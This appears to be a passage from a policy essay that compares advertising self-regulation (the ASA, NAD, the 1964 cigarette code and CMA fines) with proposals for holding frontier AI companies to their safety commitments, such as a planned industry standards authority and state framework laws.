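Both accounts could be partly true. An employee whose job includes briefing an evaluator could break a legitimate confidentiality rule while doing so. OpenAI could also have enforced such a rule more harshly than usual because the conversations were awkward for it. To decide, an adjudicator would need to know what the researchers shared, what the policy allowed, and how OpenAI had treated other people who did the same. The public has none of this information. In an advertising case, both sides could have given their evidence to the ASA Council,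 which would have published its reasons.

Whoever is right, employees at other AI companies now have reason to be careful about what they tell an evaluator. A company could reduce the damage by signing an agreement with the evaluator in advance that sets out what information its staff may share and who settles any disagreement about it.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The standards body that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed in July 2026 would take over some of these judgements. Companies would submit frontier models, the most capable ones, up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception, according to Nguyen and colleagues. Taking part would be voluntary at first, but later required to release a model in the United States. Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, adds that the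 body could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if models became too dangerous.

The plan is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). American brokerage firms pay for FINRA, but a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. Members from outside the industry must outnumber industry members on FINRA's board. This doesn't fully prevent capture, because public members can have financial interests too. Nguyen and colleagues describe a worry that such interests may gradually turn the board away from the public's priorities.

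Anthropic, OpenAI and Google began their talks before Anthropic's chief executive publicly called for shared testing and auditing on 12 September, The Information reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the joint work three days later, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

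By then the White House had drafted an executive order for the federal part of the plan, but the order had not won enough support inside the administration, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). 李's Chinese-language account, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes the delay to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. It adds that the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further.

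On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The report relies on unnamed sources, and both Stan and 李 rely on the report, so the three articles count as one piece of evidence about the plan.

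The authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents and certify independent auditors. According to 李, it would also specify how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, which would give an auditor something definite to check. The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but some members of the group doubted that it had the resources to keep up. The companies also had not announced what the authority could do to a company that did not comply.

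### Arguments over the authority

Hassabis expects that most of the new authority's funding would have to come from the industry, because testing advanced models takes expensive computing power and people whom AI companies would pay very well. British advertisers fund the ASA for similar reasons, but there are thousands of them. If three AI companies supplied equal shares of the new authority's budget, no levy could hide who was paying, and any one of them could remove a third of the budget by leaving.

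Nguyen and colleagues would deal with this by dividing the work. Funders outside the industry would pay for writing the standards, while AI companies would pay for shared testing tools. Institutions with a record of serving the public would carry out the evaluations. The companies would also have to promise funding and access together for several years, including access to models they use only internally, so that they couldn't punish a bad report by quietly withdrawing either. This seems a better answer than a lay majority on the board alone, because outsiders can't do much if the authority has no money or no model to test.

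Finding the outsiders may be difficult. 李 lists possible leaders, some of whom the working group had not yet approached, including former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. The possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Both know the subject far better than most people outside AI. But Christiano would have to give up his OpenAI seat to be independent in the way the ASA's lay members are, and METR relies on AI companies for access to their models.

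Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Gomez accepts that AI needs rules but objects to who writes them. Cohere competes with the three companies and would benefit if they were weaker, but it is reasonable for it to object to a judge that its rivals are setting up. The three founders may also decide which models count as frontier models. Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be in the first round of assessments, though the authority's standards could reach them later. Some people in the industry fear that these developers would have little say in rules that could eventually keep them out of the market.

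Others doubt that companies should do this job at all. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI. The same three companies and Microsoft had earlier founded another safety group, the Frontier Model Forum. A person who had worked with it told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes create a new organisation to respond to public worry. But the new plan will go further than a discussion group if the authority certifies auditors and they publish their findings.

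Gadinis, writing a week before the plan became public, partly defends the loss of federal oversight. He argues that since a Supreme Court decision in June 2026, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the president, so a federal AI regulator would too. A president could then dismiss the official in charge to get a particular model released or a particular company punished. Gadinis would prefer that an independent board write the standards and outside auditors check that companies meet them. California has begun to register auditors, but they have no written standard to audit against.

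His precedent is international accounting. The profession set up a committee in 1973 to write its own standards and ran it as a club for about 25 years. In 2001 a board replaced the committee, and its full-time members left their firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. Since 2009 a group of public regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board but has no other power over it. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

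The AI companies could copy that division of powers without giving any president control over individual decisions. The arrangement would still need a small government role. The accountants reformed their standards body only after the SEC refused to recognise its standards otherwise.

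## What a breach costs the company

Even a fair ruling changes little if a company can ignore it without consequence. Most advertising self-regulators cannot fine anyone, so they depend on advertisers having something else to lose, such as their reputation or access to advertising space.

### Sanctions, from weakest to strongest

The mildest sanction is a published ruling. It works on companies that dislike bad publicity but can backfire with one that wants attention. In 2010 Largo Foods, the maker of Hunky Dorys crisps, ran a rugby-themed campaign in Ireland that showed women in suggestive poses. More than 300 people complained, and the Advertising Standards Authority of Ireland condemned the campaign. A year later Largo ran a nearly identical campaign with Gaelic football in place of rugby, which drew 82 complaints.

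The Irish Times' *Self-regulation isn't all it's advertised to be* reports that the Irish authority found Largo had "deliberately flouted the code" to generate complaints and publicity. Largo was not a member, so the authority had no direct power to punish it. Conor Pope, the paper's consumer correspondent, thought the company had gained publicity that money could not buy. In the same article, he described a ruling against a dog-training school but left out its name so as not to advertise it. The school therefore didn't get the publicity Largo did, but readers also couldn't tell which school to avoid.

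An order to withdraw an advertisement costs the company more, at least if it still has a use for the advertisement. If the order comes after a poster campaign has ended, complying costs almost nothing. The maker of Securex soap wanted six months to change its packaging, presumably because replacing packaging already on sale is slow and expensive.

The media can refuse an advertisement whether or not the advertiser cooperates. Free TV Australia, which represents the country's commercial broadcasters, checks advertisements before they air. If the advertising panel later finds a breach, Free TV withdraws its approval and tells the stations, according to Deloitte Access Economics' *Assessing the benefits of a self-regulatory advertising complaints handling system* (2017). Media owners can also refuse all advertisements for a product without waiting for a ruling. *The New Yorker* and *Saturday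 Review* stopped accepting cigarette advertisements around the start of 1964, as Calfee noted in a 1985 working paper for the FTC. A mistaken refusal can do real damage, as Tax Returned found.

Under compulsory pre-clearance, a company must get each advertisement approved before using it. British poster companies can require this of persistent offenders. In 1964, American cigarette makers accepted it for all their advertising, whether or not they had broken a rule. Pre-clearance removes the profit from a breach because the advertisement never appears, but it also delays honest advertisements.

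A trade body's last resort is to expel a member. An expelled company loses its say in the rules and can no longer claim to be in good standing, so the threat of expulsion deters only companies that value those things. It could not deter Largo, which had never joined, and a member that plans to break the rules can resign first.

### High compliance without fines

Advertisers mostly obey these bodies anyway. Australia's self-regulatory body, Ad Standards, has no legislation behind it, yet its *Submission to the ACCC Digital Platforms Inquiry* (2018) reports that 97% of the industry complied with its panel's decisions. This figure measures compliance with rulings, so we can infer very little from it about how many advertisements follow the code.

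Deloitte's report, which relies on the Australian body's own annual reports, gives the rates for earlier years:

| Year | Cases upheld, or withdrawn before a decision | Advertisements not changed or stopped | Compliance rate | Rate without one advertiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 72 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2010 | 78 | 1 | 99% | 99% |
| 2012 | 93 | 3 | 97% | 98% |
| 2014 | 92 | 21 | 77% | 98% |
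| 2016 | 114 | 18 | 84% | 94% |

The 97% compliance rate that Ad Standards reported in 2018 is well above the 84% for 2016. Compliance may have improved in 2017, or the higher figure may leave out the one advertiser that accounted for 47 of the 67 refusals between 2008 and 2016. Deloitte is right that the other advertisers were highly compliant. But most companies would comply with a polite request, so the test of the sanctions is whether they work on a persistent offender.

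The rate also includes advertisers who withdrew an advertisement before the panel ruled. If, for example, 30 of the 114 cases in 2016 ended this way, the panel would have ruled against 84 advertisements, and the 18 refusals would put compliance with its rulings at 79%.

Deloitte Access Economics attributes the high rates of compliance to pressure from other companies, concern for reputation and the threat of government regulation. Gatekeepers who can block an ad probably matter at least as much. Television advertisers obeyed every ruling, but they had little choice once Free TV withdrew its approval. The companies that refused tended to be small or medium-sized businesses with signs on their own premises, where no media owner could intervene and the business would have to pay for a new sign. Queensland has since passed a law under which a business that defies a ruling can lose its vehicle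 registrations.

An advertiser also loses little by complying when its campaign is nearly over. In 2015 the Australian body resolved more than 70% of complaints within 42 days and more than 95% within 56. This is quick by British standards, but a four-week campaign would often have finished by then. Deloitte acknowledges that a slow decision may come after a campaign has ended, but the advertiser still counts as complying.

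An advertiser could even withdraw every condemned advertisement, replace each one with a near copy and keep a perfect compliance record. Largo's second campaign shows that this is plausible.

Online advertising was a weak point in 2018. Ad Standards upheld 19.5% of its online cases in 2016, compared with 13.3% of all cases. It told the inquiry that platforms must remove advertisements found in breach, as broadcasters already did, and must pay their share of the system's costs. Its 97% compliance rate therefore depended a good deal on media that were losing advertising to the internet.

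### When a breach pays

A simple calculation shows why a company that cares only about money might break the code. Suppose a misleading campaign earns £500,000. There is a 10% chance that somebody detects the breach and a 50% chance that the panel then upholds the complaint. If it does, the company loses £50,000 in legal fees, wasted artwork and goodwill. The expected cost of the breach is:

0.10 × 0.50 × £50,000 = £2,500

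The company can expect a net gain of £497,500. To see what would change this, suppose also that the campaign lasts 20 weeks, earns £25,000 a week and normally ends before the ruling.

| Change to the system | Chance of an upheld complaint | Expected gain from the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | £497,500 |
| The loss rises from £50,000 to £10 million | 5% | £0 |
| The advertisement comes down after two weeks | 5% | £475,000 |
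| It comes down after two weeks, and detection and an upheld complaint are each 90% likely | 81% | £95,000 |
| Pre-clearance blocks the advertisement | Not needed | £0 |

A 5% chance of losing £10 million costs the company £500,000 on average, which cancels the gain. Faster removal makes little difference by itself because 95% of the time nobody removes the advertisement. It has a large effect only when detection improves too, which is a good argument for automated monitoring like that of Britain's ASA.

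The company gains less than the full £500,000 by misleading people, because an honest campaign would also have earned something. If an honest campaign would have earned £400,000, the gain is only £100,000, and an expected penalty above that amount should deter the company. If the chance of an upheld complaint is 5%, the loss from one would have to be more than £2 million.

Many companies also worry about their reputation beyond a single campaign, so the £50,000 may be much too low for a famous brand. It could be too high for a small firm that customers use once and never hear about again. A self-regulatory body that relies on publicity therefore has the most influence over companies that already had the most reason to follow the rules.

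Large fines are also risky because panels make mistakes. A £10 million fine imposed with as little warning as Tax Returned received could ruin a company that had done nothing wrong.

### The Cigarette Advertising Code of 1964

American cigarette makers tried combining a large private fine with compulsory pre-clearance. In January 1964 the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer. The FTC then moved to require health warnings on packets and in advertisements from 1 January 1965. In spring 1964 nine manufacturers announced a Cigarette Advertising Code to show Congress that the industry could regulate itself, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. The code took effect on the day the warnings were due.

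Time reported that the companies wanted a "czar" like the one who ran professional football, with an absolute veto over their advertising. That June, Time's *Tobacco* reported that they had chosen Robert Meyner, a lawyer and former governor of New Jersey. Neither Meyner nor the staff could work for a tobacco manufacturer or own shares in one.

*Decision and Aftermath* (Pontius, 1966) reproduces the code in full. Companies had to submit every advertisement to Meyner before using it, unless Meyner had exempted that type. They could not advertise in comic books, in college publications or on programmes aimed mainly at people under 21. Models had to be at least 25 and look it. Advertisements could not show athletes smoking or present cigarettes as essential to success or sexual attraction. Meyner had to approve any health claim, which needed either sound scientific evidence or a disclaimer.

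Meyner could order a company to pay up to $100,000 for each violation after a hearing, and could make the violation public. The code called the payment "liquidated damages, and not as a penalty", presumably because courts are reluctant to enforce private penalties. The money would go to Meyner's office. Nobody else could sue under the code, including a parent who saw a cigarette advertisement in a comic book.

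By December 1964 Meyner's office was reviewing 30 or 40 items a day, from vending-machine labels to ballpark billboards, and Meyner had reportedly required changes to most of the advertisements for more than 150 brands. Meyner judged the total impression an advertisement made, whereas the FTC had tended to examine particular words and phrases. Companies also had to drop adjectives that made a filter sound effective, such as "Micronite" in Kent's advertisements and "Deep-Weave" in Viceroy's.

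Companies did change their advertisements, but often only superficially. In January 1964 Winston used the words "flavor that goes with fun" with a young couple on a skiing date. By October, as companies prepared for the code, the same words appeared with an older couple watching home movies. Advertisements for Pall Mall and Lucky Strike hardly changed. Pontius, who had worked in advertising, compared the brands' advertisements before and after and concluded that the code had failed to change their main thrust. This is a judgement, but the examples support it reasonably well.

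In the FTC working paper, the economist Calfee reports that companies were widely thought to have followed most of the code almost from its publication. That fits Pontius's conclusion, because a cigarette maker could obey the rules on age, athletes and filters and still make smoking look pleasant.

Some of the rules also suited the industry. In 1953 and 1954, smaller manufacturers had promoted filters by playing on smokers' fears, and cigarette sales per person fell by 8.9% in two years. Contemporaries blamed the advertising for much of the drop, though new research on cancer must have contributed. The code stopped companies from competing over health, and by 1966, *Time* wrote, cigarette salesmen had "just about been reduced to saying that a smoke is a smoke". The same restriction also stopped companies from reminding customers that cigarettes were dangerous.

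The restraint may even have hurt smokers. Average nicotine content fell by roughly 40% in under four years in the late 1950s, while companies competed over tar and nicotine. The decline slowed considerably after the FTC secured a ban on tar and nicotine claims in 1960, which the 1964 code reinforced. But it was uncertain how much weaker cigarettes benefited smokers' health, partly because smokers could inhale more deeply to compensate.

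On 25 March 1966 the FTC reversed its position and told manufacturers they could state tar and nicotine levels. Lorillard, the maker of Kent, resigned from the code within a week and was reportedly preparing a new brand to take advantage of the change. Meyner refused to accept the FTC's new position. In May, American Tobacco began printing the figures on packets of Carlton and advertising them in newspapers.

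Lorillard's resignation showed the weakness of fines in a voluntary code. A company that leaves may still owe money for what it did as a member, but it can't be fined for its later advertisements. The threat of a $100,000 fine therefore works only if leaving would hurt the company more than staying and obeying. In 1964, refusing to join might have angered Congress. By March 1966 the government itself was encouraging what the code restricted, so Lorillard had much less to fear from leaving.

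It is unclear whether Meyner ever imposed a fine. Pre-clearance would have left few occasions for one, since he could reject an advertisement before the public saw it. Richards, Tye and Fischer, in *The tobacco industry's code of advertising in the United States*, report that the industry "quietly dismantled" the administrative and enforcement provisions soon after adopting the code and omitted them completely from the 1990 revision. They also found that companies regularly violated the code's main provisions over the 32 years reviewed, and that companies kept citing the code to argue against further regulation.

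The government eventually banned cigarette advertising on radio and television. In July 1969 Joseph Cullman, speaking for the industry's Tobacco Institute, told a Senate subcommittee that manufacturers would agree to end such advertising by September 1970, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Public Health Cigarette Smoking Act of 1969*. President Nixon signed the ban into law on 1 April 1970. EBSCO's *Cigarette advertising ban* explains that the Senate delayed its start until 2 January 1971 so that commercials could run during the New Year's Day football games.

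The ban applied to every manufacturer, however well it had followed the code, so fear of legislation restrains a single company less than it restrains an industry. If nine companies share the blame for one company's misleading advertisement, that company keeps all the extra sales but suffers only part of the political damage. Meyner's power to fine let him make the offender pay for the risk it imposed on the others, and the code might have worked better if the companies had kept that power.

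### What an AI company loses

An AI company that breaks a purely voluntary promise faces no equivalent of Meyner's fine. It can still lose its reputation, staff, customers or political goodwill, but nobody sets the size of those losses in advance.

Damage to its reputation is the most obvious loss for a company and may be the easiest to bear. Four AI companies weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause despite the prospect of criticism. Bad publicity hurts a business most when customers can easily switch to a rival with a better record. Anthropic was one of the four, yet no company received a better grade from the Future of Life Institute in 2026.

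Employees may have more influence. AI companies compete for a small number of skilled researchers, some of whom will have chosen their employer because of its safety promises. If they resign over a broken promise, the company loses knowledge that it can't quickly replace. But it also loses the people most likely to object next time, so a wave of resignations could make later breaches easier.

Customers don't always reward caution. In February 2026, Anthropic responded to commercial pressure in two different ways. It lost its Pentagon contract rather than lift its limits on use, but it also weakened its promise to pause, apparently because it feared falling behind its rivals.

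In both cases the company faced negative consequences for keeping its promise, so neither case shows what would happen to a company that broke one. If an AI company reversed a breach because its researchers or customers were leaving, that would be much better evidence that these informal penalties work.

Political goodwill is just as unreliable. A company that breaks a promise to a government may invite a law or lose its influence over one. But the Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions from Anthropic, and a new administration may not care about a promise its predecessor obtained. Lorillard had a similar experience when the FTC changed its position on tar. As with cigarettes, a new law would apply to careful companies too.

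The expected cost of a breach looks like a weaker deterrent in AI than in advertising, because outsiders have trouble seeing what happens inside an AI company. Suppose, using invented figures, that skipping a six-week safety test brings a company $200 million in earlier sales, that the omission has a 10% chance of becoming public, and that the public then has a 50% chance of taking it seriously. The test would make commercial sense only if the resulting damage exceeded $4 billion. This calculation leaves out the chance that the untested model causes a disaster for which the company has to pay. It also leaves out conscience, which surely influences some of the people making such decisions, but it would be unwise to design a code that depends on it.

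A company can also avoid much of the damage from a breach by amending its own framework. Critics then have to explain why the amendment matters, which is harder than pointing to a plain breach. Lorillard, by contrast, had to resign publicly from the cigarette code.

One remedy would be a notice period. If the cigarette code had required members to give a year's notice before leaving, Lorillard would have remained bound until March 1967. An AI company could likewise promise that any weaker version of its framework will take effect only after a year, or apply only to models it has not yet begun to train. The company could still break that promise, but it could no longer lower the standard for a dangerous model that was almost ready for sale and call the change an ordinary update.

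### Withdrawing a model

Withdrawal is the advertising sanction that transfers best to AI, provided that the company runs the model on its own servers, where it can switch the model off for everyone or restrict what it does. Withdrawal may hurt an AI company more than an advertiser. A ruling that takes 23 weeks comes too late to affect a 20-week campaign, but a company that expected to sell access to a model for a year would still lose 29 weeks of revenue. The sanction loses most of its effect if the company has already replaced the model with a newer one.

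Withdrawal also hurts customers who have built the model into their own products. A hospital or a bank might need months to test a substitute. Customers' complaints would give the company a defensible reason to delay, so a code should specify in advance which breaches require immediate removal and which allow time for a replacement. Even immediate removal would leave some harm, because people would still have any dangerous instructions the model had already given them.

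Withdrawal does not work for open-weight models, because the company cannot recall the copies people have downloaded, and those copies can still be used. Most enforcement therefore has to happen before release, as it did when Meyner reviewed cigarette advertisements. A fine imposed after release can at most discourage the next company, but a reviewer who finds a serious fault beforehand can still prevent the harm.

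## What the law adds behind the code

Lorillard could leave the American cigarette code in 1966 because no law required it to stay. Governments can back an industry's code with law in several ways, and some make it much harder for a company to leave than others. Four of these methods have applied to British advertising.

| Relation between code and law | What the public authority does | British example |
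|---|---|---|
| Threat to legislate | Warns that it will write a law if the industry does not improve | The ministerial warning of 1974 |
| Referral | Takes over cases that the industry body cannot resolve | Misleading advertisements since 1988 |
| Co-regulation | Delegates daily enforcement and keeps the final say | Television and radio since 2004 |
| Replacement by statute | Puts its own rule in place of the industry's | Less healthy food since 2026 |

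### The threats of 1962 and 1974

In 1962 the Molony Committee endorsed voluntary control and, according to the ASA, rejected the case for the main alternative, a statutory regulator like the American FTC. The industry avoided legislation only on condition of good behaviour.

By May 1974 Shirley Williams, the new consumer protection secretary, doubted that the industry had met the condition. According to the Advertising Association's *Half a century of building more trust in advertising* (2024), she told the association's conference that the industry could not be judge and jury of its own code. John Methven, who ran the new Office of Fair Trading, added that the ASA and CAP had very little money and that hardly anyone had heard of the ASA. The industry had reason to take them seriously, because two years earlier Williams's party had proposed a National Consumers' Authority funded by a levy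 on advertising.

The ASA then had ten staff and a budget of £50,000, which the Advertising Association provided. Eight months after the conference, the industry launched Asbof and its levy. In the levy's first year, the ASA's staff grew to 27 and complaints rose from 516 to 4,086, presumably because the ASA had spent some of the new money on advertising itself, so more people knew where to complain.

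Outsiders also gained seats on the ASA Council, though accounts differ on how many. The Advertising Association says outsiders previously had no voice in investigating complaints, and that the reformed council had eight lay members and four from advertising. The ASA says the old council already had six independent members and six from the industry, and that the new rules allowed the industry up to half the seats. If the ASA is right, the new rules by themselves would have let the industry keep its existing share. The Advertising Association is a trade body describing its own reform, so it has some reason to make the earlier arrangement look bad.

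Either way, the threat produced money and a stronger council within months, probably faster than legislation would have. But the threat created no legal duty. If an advertiser defied the ASA in 1980, the ASA still could not refer the case to a public authority.

### Referral, from 1988 to the CMA's fines

The Control of Misleading Advertisements Regulations of 1988 changed that by allowing the ASA to refer advertisers to the Office of Fair Trading if they kept making misleading claims and refused to cooperate. The regulations implemented European legislation in a way that left the ASA as the main regulator of misleading advertising, which the ASA's *History of self-regulation* attributes to all-party support for the system. New regulations replaced these in 2008, and Trading Standards took over from the Office of Fair Trading as the legal backstop in 2013.

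Legal enforcement covers only part of the code. An offensive poster may break the code without misleading anyone, and Trading Standards would then have no misleading or unfair claim to take to court.

The UK government says referrals are rare because most advertisers agree to withdraw the advertisement and fear bad publicity. Perhaps they also fear being referred. But the law may add little if media owners would refuse the advertisement anyway. Referrals could be rare whether or not the threat of one influences advertisers.

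Parliament has since given the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) a much stronger power. Since 6 April 2025 it has been able to decide that a company has broken consumer law without first going to court, and to fine the company up to 10% of its global turnover (Linklaters, 2025). The CMA can act without a referral from the ASA. The advertising codes have had to follow the law, and the law firm Mishcon de Reya reports that the ASA has published amended rules to match the new Act.

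The CMA had opened 20 investigations by October 2026, according to *Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026), a progress report by its head of consumer protection. Since April it had settled seven cases, imposed more than £11.8 million in fines and ordered more than £2.3 million in redress. In one case, it fined the ticket seller StubHub nearly £900,000 for hiding compulsory fees until late in the purchase, and ordered refunds for more than 50,000 customers (Young, 2026, *StubHub Fined £900k for Hidden Ticket Fees as CMA Refunds 50,000 Fans*).

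The misleading campaign in the earlier example earns £500,000 and has a 5% chance of ending in a penalty. A £900,000 fine would cost the company £45,000 on average, which is far too little to deter it. If the company has a turnover of £1 billion, though, the maximum fine is £100 million, which would cost it £5 million on average. The legal maximum is therefore high enough to deter, but the fines so far have been much smaller.

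### Delegated powers over broadcasting

By 2000 Britain had four separate advertising regulators, which confused the public and made compliance harder for companies. The industry proposed a single place for complaints. The Communications Act 2003 then required Ofcom to explore self-regulation, and an order in 2004 allowed it to contract out its work on broadcast advertising. Ofcom and the industry's broadcasting bodies signed a deed. According to the UK government, the process took just under two years. Ofcom estimates that it still performs 10% to 20% of its original functions.

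The ASA had been hearing complaints since 1962, but the legal documents let a judge trace its authority to rule on television advertisements from the Act to the order to the deed. In December 2026 the High Court found no comparable authority for CAP's own judgments on other advertising.

The ASA has resisted closer government supervision. *Independent Audit of the ASA's Commitment to Good Regulation* (Paraskeva, 2017) reported that the business department had pressed for statutory oversight and wanted the ASA to come under the Regulators' Code, a set of standards for statutory regulators. The ASA feared that government audits would follow and fatally compromise its independence, so in 2014 it published a similar commitment of its own. Paraskeva thought the two documents matched well.

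Much of the criticism in the audit came from companies' compliance staff, who complained about slow decisions and a lack of technical expertise. The law can protect companies from a careless self-regulator, as Tax Returned found, though people usually think of it as protecting the public from a lenient one.

### The food restrictions of 2026

The government's restrictions on advertising less healthy food came into force at the start of 2026. Companies may not show ads for identifiable less healthy products on television or on-demand services between 5.30am and 9pm, or in paid online space at any time, according to *ASA bans ads by Mars and Morley’s under new HFSS rules* (West, 2026).

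New Zealand's industry board asked whether children made up at least 25% of an advertisement's expected audience. The British rule depends on the time of broadcast, which makes it easier to apply because nobody has to estimate the audience, but it also misses some of the harm. It prohibits a burger advertisement at 8pm even if nearly every viewer is an adult, and allows the same advertisement at 9.05pm even if 500,000 children are still watching.

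The ASA applies the restrictions, so the industry's own regulator still judges the cases in this area, although the industry no longer controls the content of the rule. West describes six rulings from July 2026. The ASA upheld a complaint against Morley's, a London chain of chicken shops, for an Instagram advertisement that showed burgers, wings and nuggets in two meal deals. It also upheld a complaint against Mars for an Instagram advertisement with two cartoon M&M's, in which the yellow oval character depicted a particular product, Peanut M&M's, and not just the brand. The ASA rejected complaints about Domino's, Papa John's and Uber Eats.

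Under the M&M's ruling, Mars may promote its brand to anyone, but not with a character shaped like a peanut sweet, a distinction many parents would find odd. Legislators can evidently write narrow rules too. The first ruling also did not prevent a second, as the ASA found against Mars again in December, according to *Mars rebuked again by UK watchdog over HFSS ad rules* (Bhowmik, 2026).

### What happens to NAD's referrals

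NAD seldom has to refer a defiant advertiser to the FTC. AdExchanger's *The FTC Supports Self-Regulation, But It’s Got ‘Concerns’* reported in September 2022 that NAD had referred two cases in the past year. Although the years differ, that is a small number compared with the 143 cases NAD closed in 2025.

Serena Viswanathan, then an associate director at the FTC, said the agency fast-tracks the cases NAD sends. An advertiser that defies NAD therefore faces FTC review sooner. The FTC still decides for itself whether the advertising broke federal law, and it may decide not to sue.

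Samuel Levine, who ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau, admitted that the agency did not have enough people to monitor the market without NAD's help. The backstop is therefore more fragile than one would think from the low number of referrals. The FTC can prioritize two cases a year but could hardly prioritize 50, so if many advertisers began to refuse, each would have less to fear.

Levine was less satisfied with the industry's rules on privacy, where he saw "a real question about what rules are being enforced". That August the FTC had asked the public 95 questions about commercial surveillance, including how effective, if at all, self-regulatory principles are.

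### A code that lost its members

An earlier privacy code shows what can happen when the government loses interest. Around the turn of the century, companies that tracked people across websites to target advertisements formed the Network Advertising Initiative while the FTC was considering whether to ask Congress for a privacy law. Members promised to tell people about the tracking and let them opt out. The FTC praised the code in 2000 but still recommended legislation.

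In 2001 new leaders at the FTC chose to enforce existing laws instead of seeking new ones. Over the next few years most of the members left. Membership recovered later in the decade, when the FTC took up online tracking again.

The timing suggests that companies joined to avoid a law and left when they no longer expected one. But the dot-com crash ruined many internet advertising firms in the same years, so some members would probably have disappeared whatever the FTC did. The later recovery is harder to explain by the crash alone, though online advertising was growing quickly by then.

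Britain's ASA survived after the threat of 1974 passed. By then it was funded through agencies' invoices, and media owners enforced its rulings even against companies that disliked them. The Network Advertising Initiative, by contrast, depended on each company choosing to remain a member. A government that can give an industry only a few months of political attention should first ask it to set up funding and gatekeepers, because these can outlast the threat.

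### When companies keep their promises

Jodi Short and Michael Toffel examined the role of law more systematically in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010). They used records from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, which limits air pollution. Some facilities had committed to policing their own compliance, and Short and Toffel asked which of them followed through with better practices and results.

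Facilities were more likely to keep the commitment if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to keep it if they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with poor records were significantly less likely to follow through, which suggests that a voluntary code may not reform the worst companies.

Regulators don't choose whom to watch at random, so closely watched facilities may have differed from others in ways the researchers could not fully account for. The finding about competitors still makes sense, because a manager who pays for cleaner equipment will worry less about the cost if inspectors are also visiting competitors' plants.

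The finding about threats need not contradict the British experience of 1974, because the threats were different. Williams threatened an entire industry with a new law, and the industry responded by building an institution. In the American study, individual facilities faced sanctions under an existing law. A manager who makes a promise because an inspector has just mentioned a fine may mainly want to end the inspection.

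All of these facilities had to obey the Clean Air Act whether or not they promised anything. The study therefore supports using self-regulation to supplement a law enforced by inspectors, but it is weak evidence for relying on a code where there is no such law.

### Broken AI promises as deception

The White House commitments of July 2023 began as a response to a threat of legislation. The administration was then preparing an executive order and said it would pursue bipartisan legislation.

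The law firm Kelley Drye's *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary* argued that the FTC could already enforce the commitments. The agency can act against a company that breaks a promise to consumers, whether the promise appears in a privacy policy, a blog post or a public forum. Senior people from all seven companies had affirmed the commitments at the White House, and some companies had repeated them on their websites. The FTC had brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow voluntary schemes for transferring Europeans' data, and had challenged false claims about following advertising codes.

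Vague wording would not necessarily protect a company, because the FTC looks at the overall impression a statement makes on a reasonable consumer. But according to the post, words such as "developing" and "prioritizing" leave room for argument, and most of the FTC's privacy cases ended in settlements. Judges have therefore had fewer chances to test this approach than the number of cases suggests.

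Deception law also holds a company only to what it has said. Suppose a developer promises to test every model for its ability to help make biological weapons, then releases one without testing it. The developer has made a false statement, though the FTC would still have to show that the promise mattered to consumers. If the developer had deleted the promise a month earlier, it would not have deceived anyone who read the new version, but the model would be just as dangerous. A lawyer protecting the company will therefore recommend fewer or vaguer promises.

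Whether the FTC acts also depends on who runs it, and the agency has answered to the president since the Supreme Court's decision of June 2026. An administration that wanted Anthropic to drop its limits on military use would be unlikely to defend those limits in court. However, state attorneys general have almost identical powers over deceptive claims and don't take orders from the president.

The CMA (2026) made a similar point when Meta launched Muse, its personal AI agent, in the UK on 24 November, saying that existing consumer law applied to it. Meta must not mislead customers or leave out key information when they sign up or use the product. A false claim about safeguards could therefore expose a company to a fine of up to 10% of its turnover, even if it had never signed a code.

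### Laws that make companies follow their own frameworks

California does more than punish deception. Its law SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who report catastrophic risks. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December, has similar aims.

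These laws turn a voluntary promise into a legal duty but leave most of its content to the company. An attorney general no longer has to prove that the company misled a consumer, but a developer with an undemanding framework can comply easily.

In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) counts three states that had laws requiring safety frameworks by August 2026. ARI considers these laws necessary but objects that they do not guarantee an adequate framework. It distinguishes checking whether a developer follows its framework from checking whether the framework is good enough. ARI's proposal would eventually let accredited private auditors help check compliance, but would leave judgements about adequacy to the government permanently.

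The fines are also small for companies of this size. If skipping a six-week test brought a developer $200 million in earlier sales, a $1 million fine would take back only 0.5% of the gain, even if it were certain to be imposed. The law may still have an effect, because it protects employees who report the breach and because a finding of illegality is harder to explain to customers than a broken promise.

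### The EU code of practice

The European Union's AI Act sets legal duties for companies that provide general-purpose AI models. Independent experts wrote a voluntary code, published on 10 July 2025, that describes one way to meet those duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board have accepted the code as an adequate way to show compliance.

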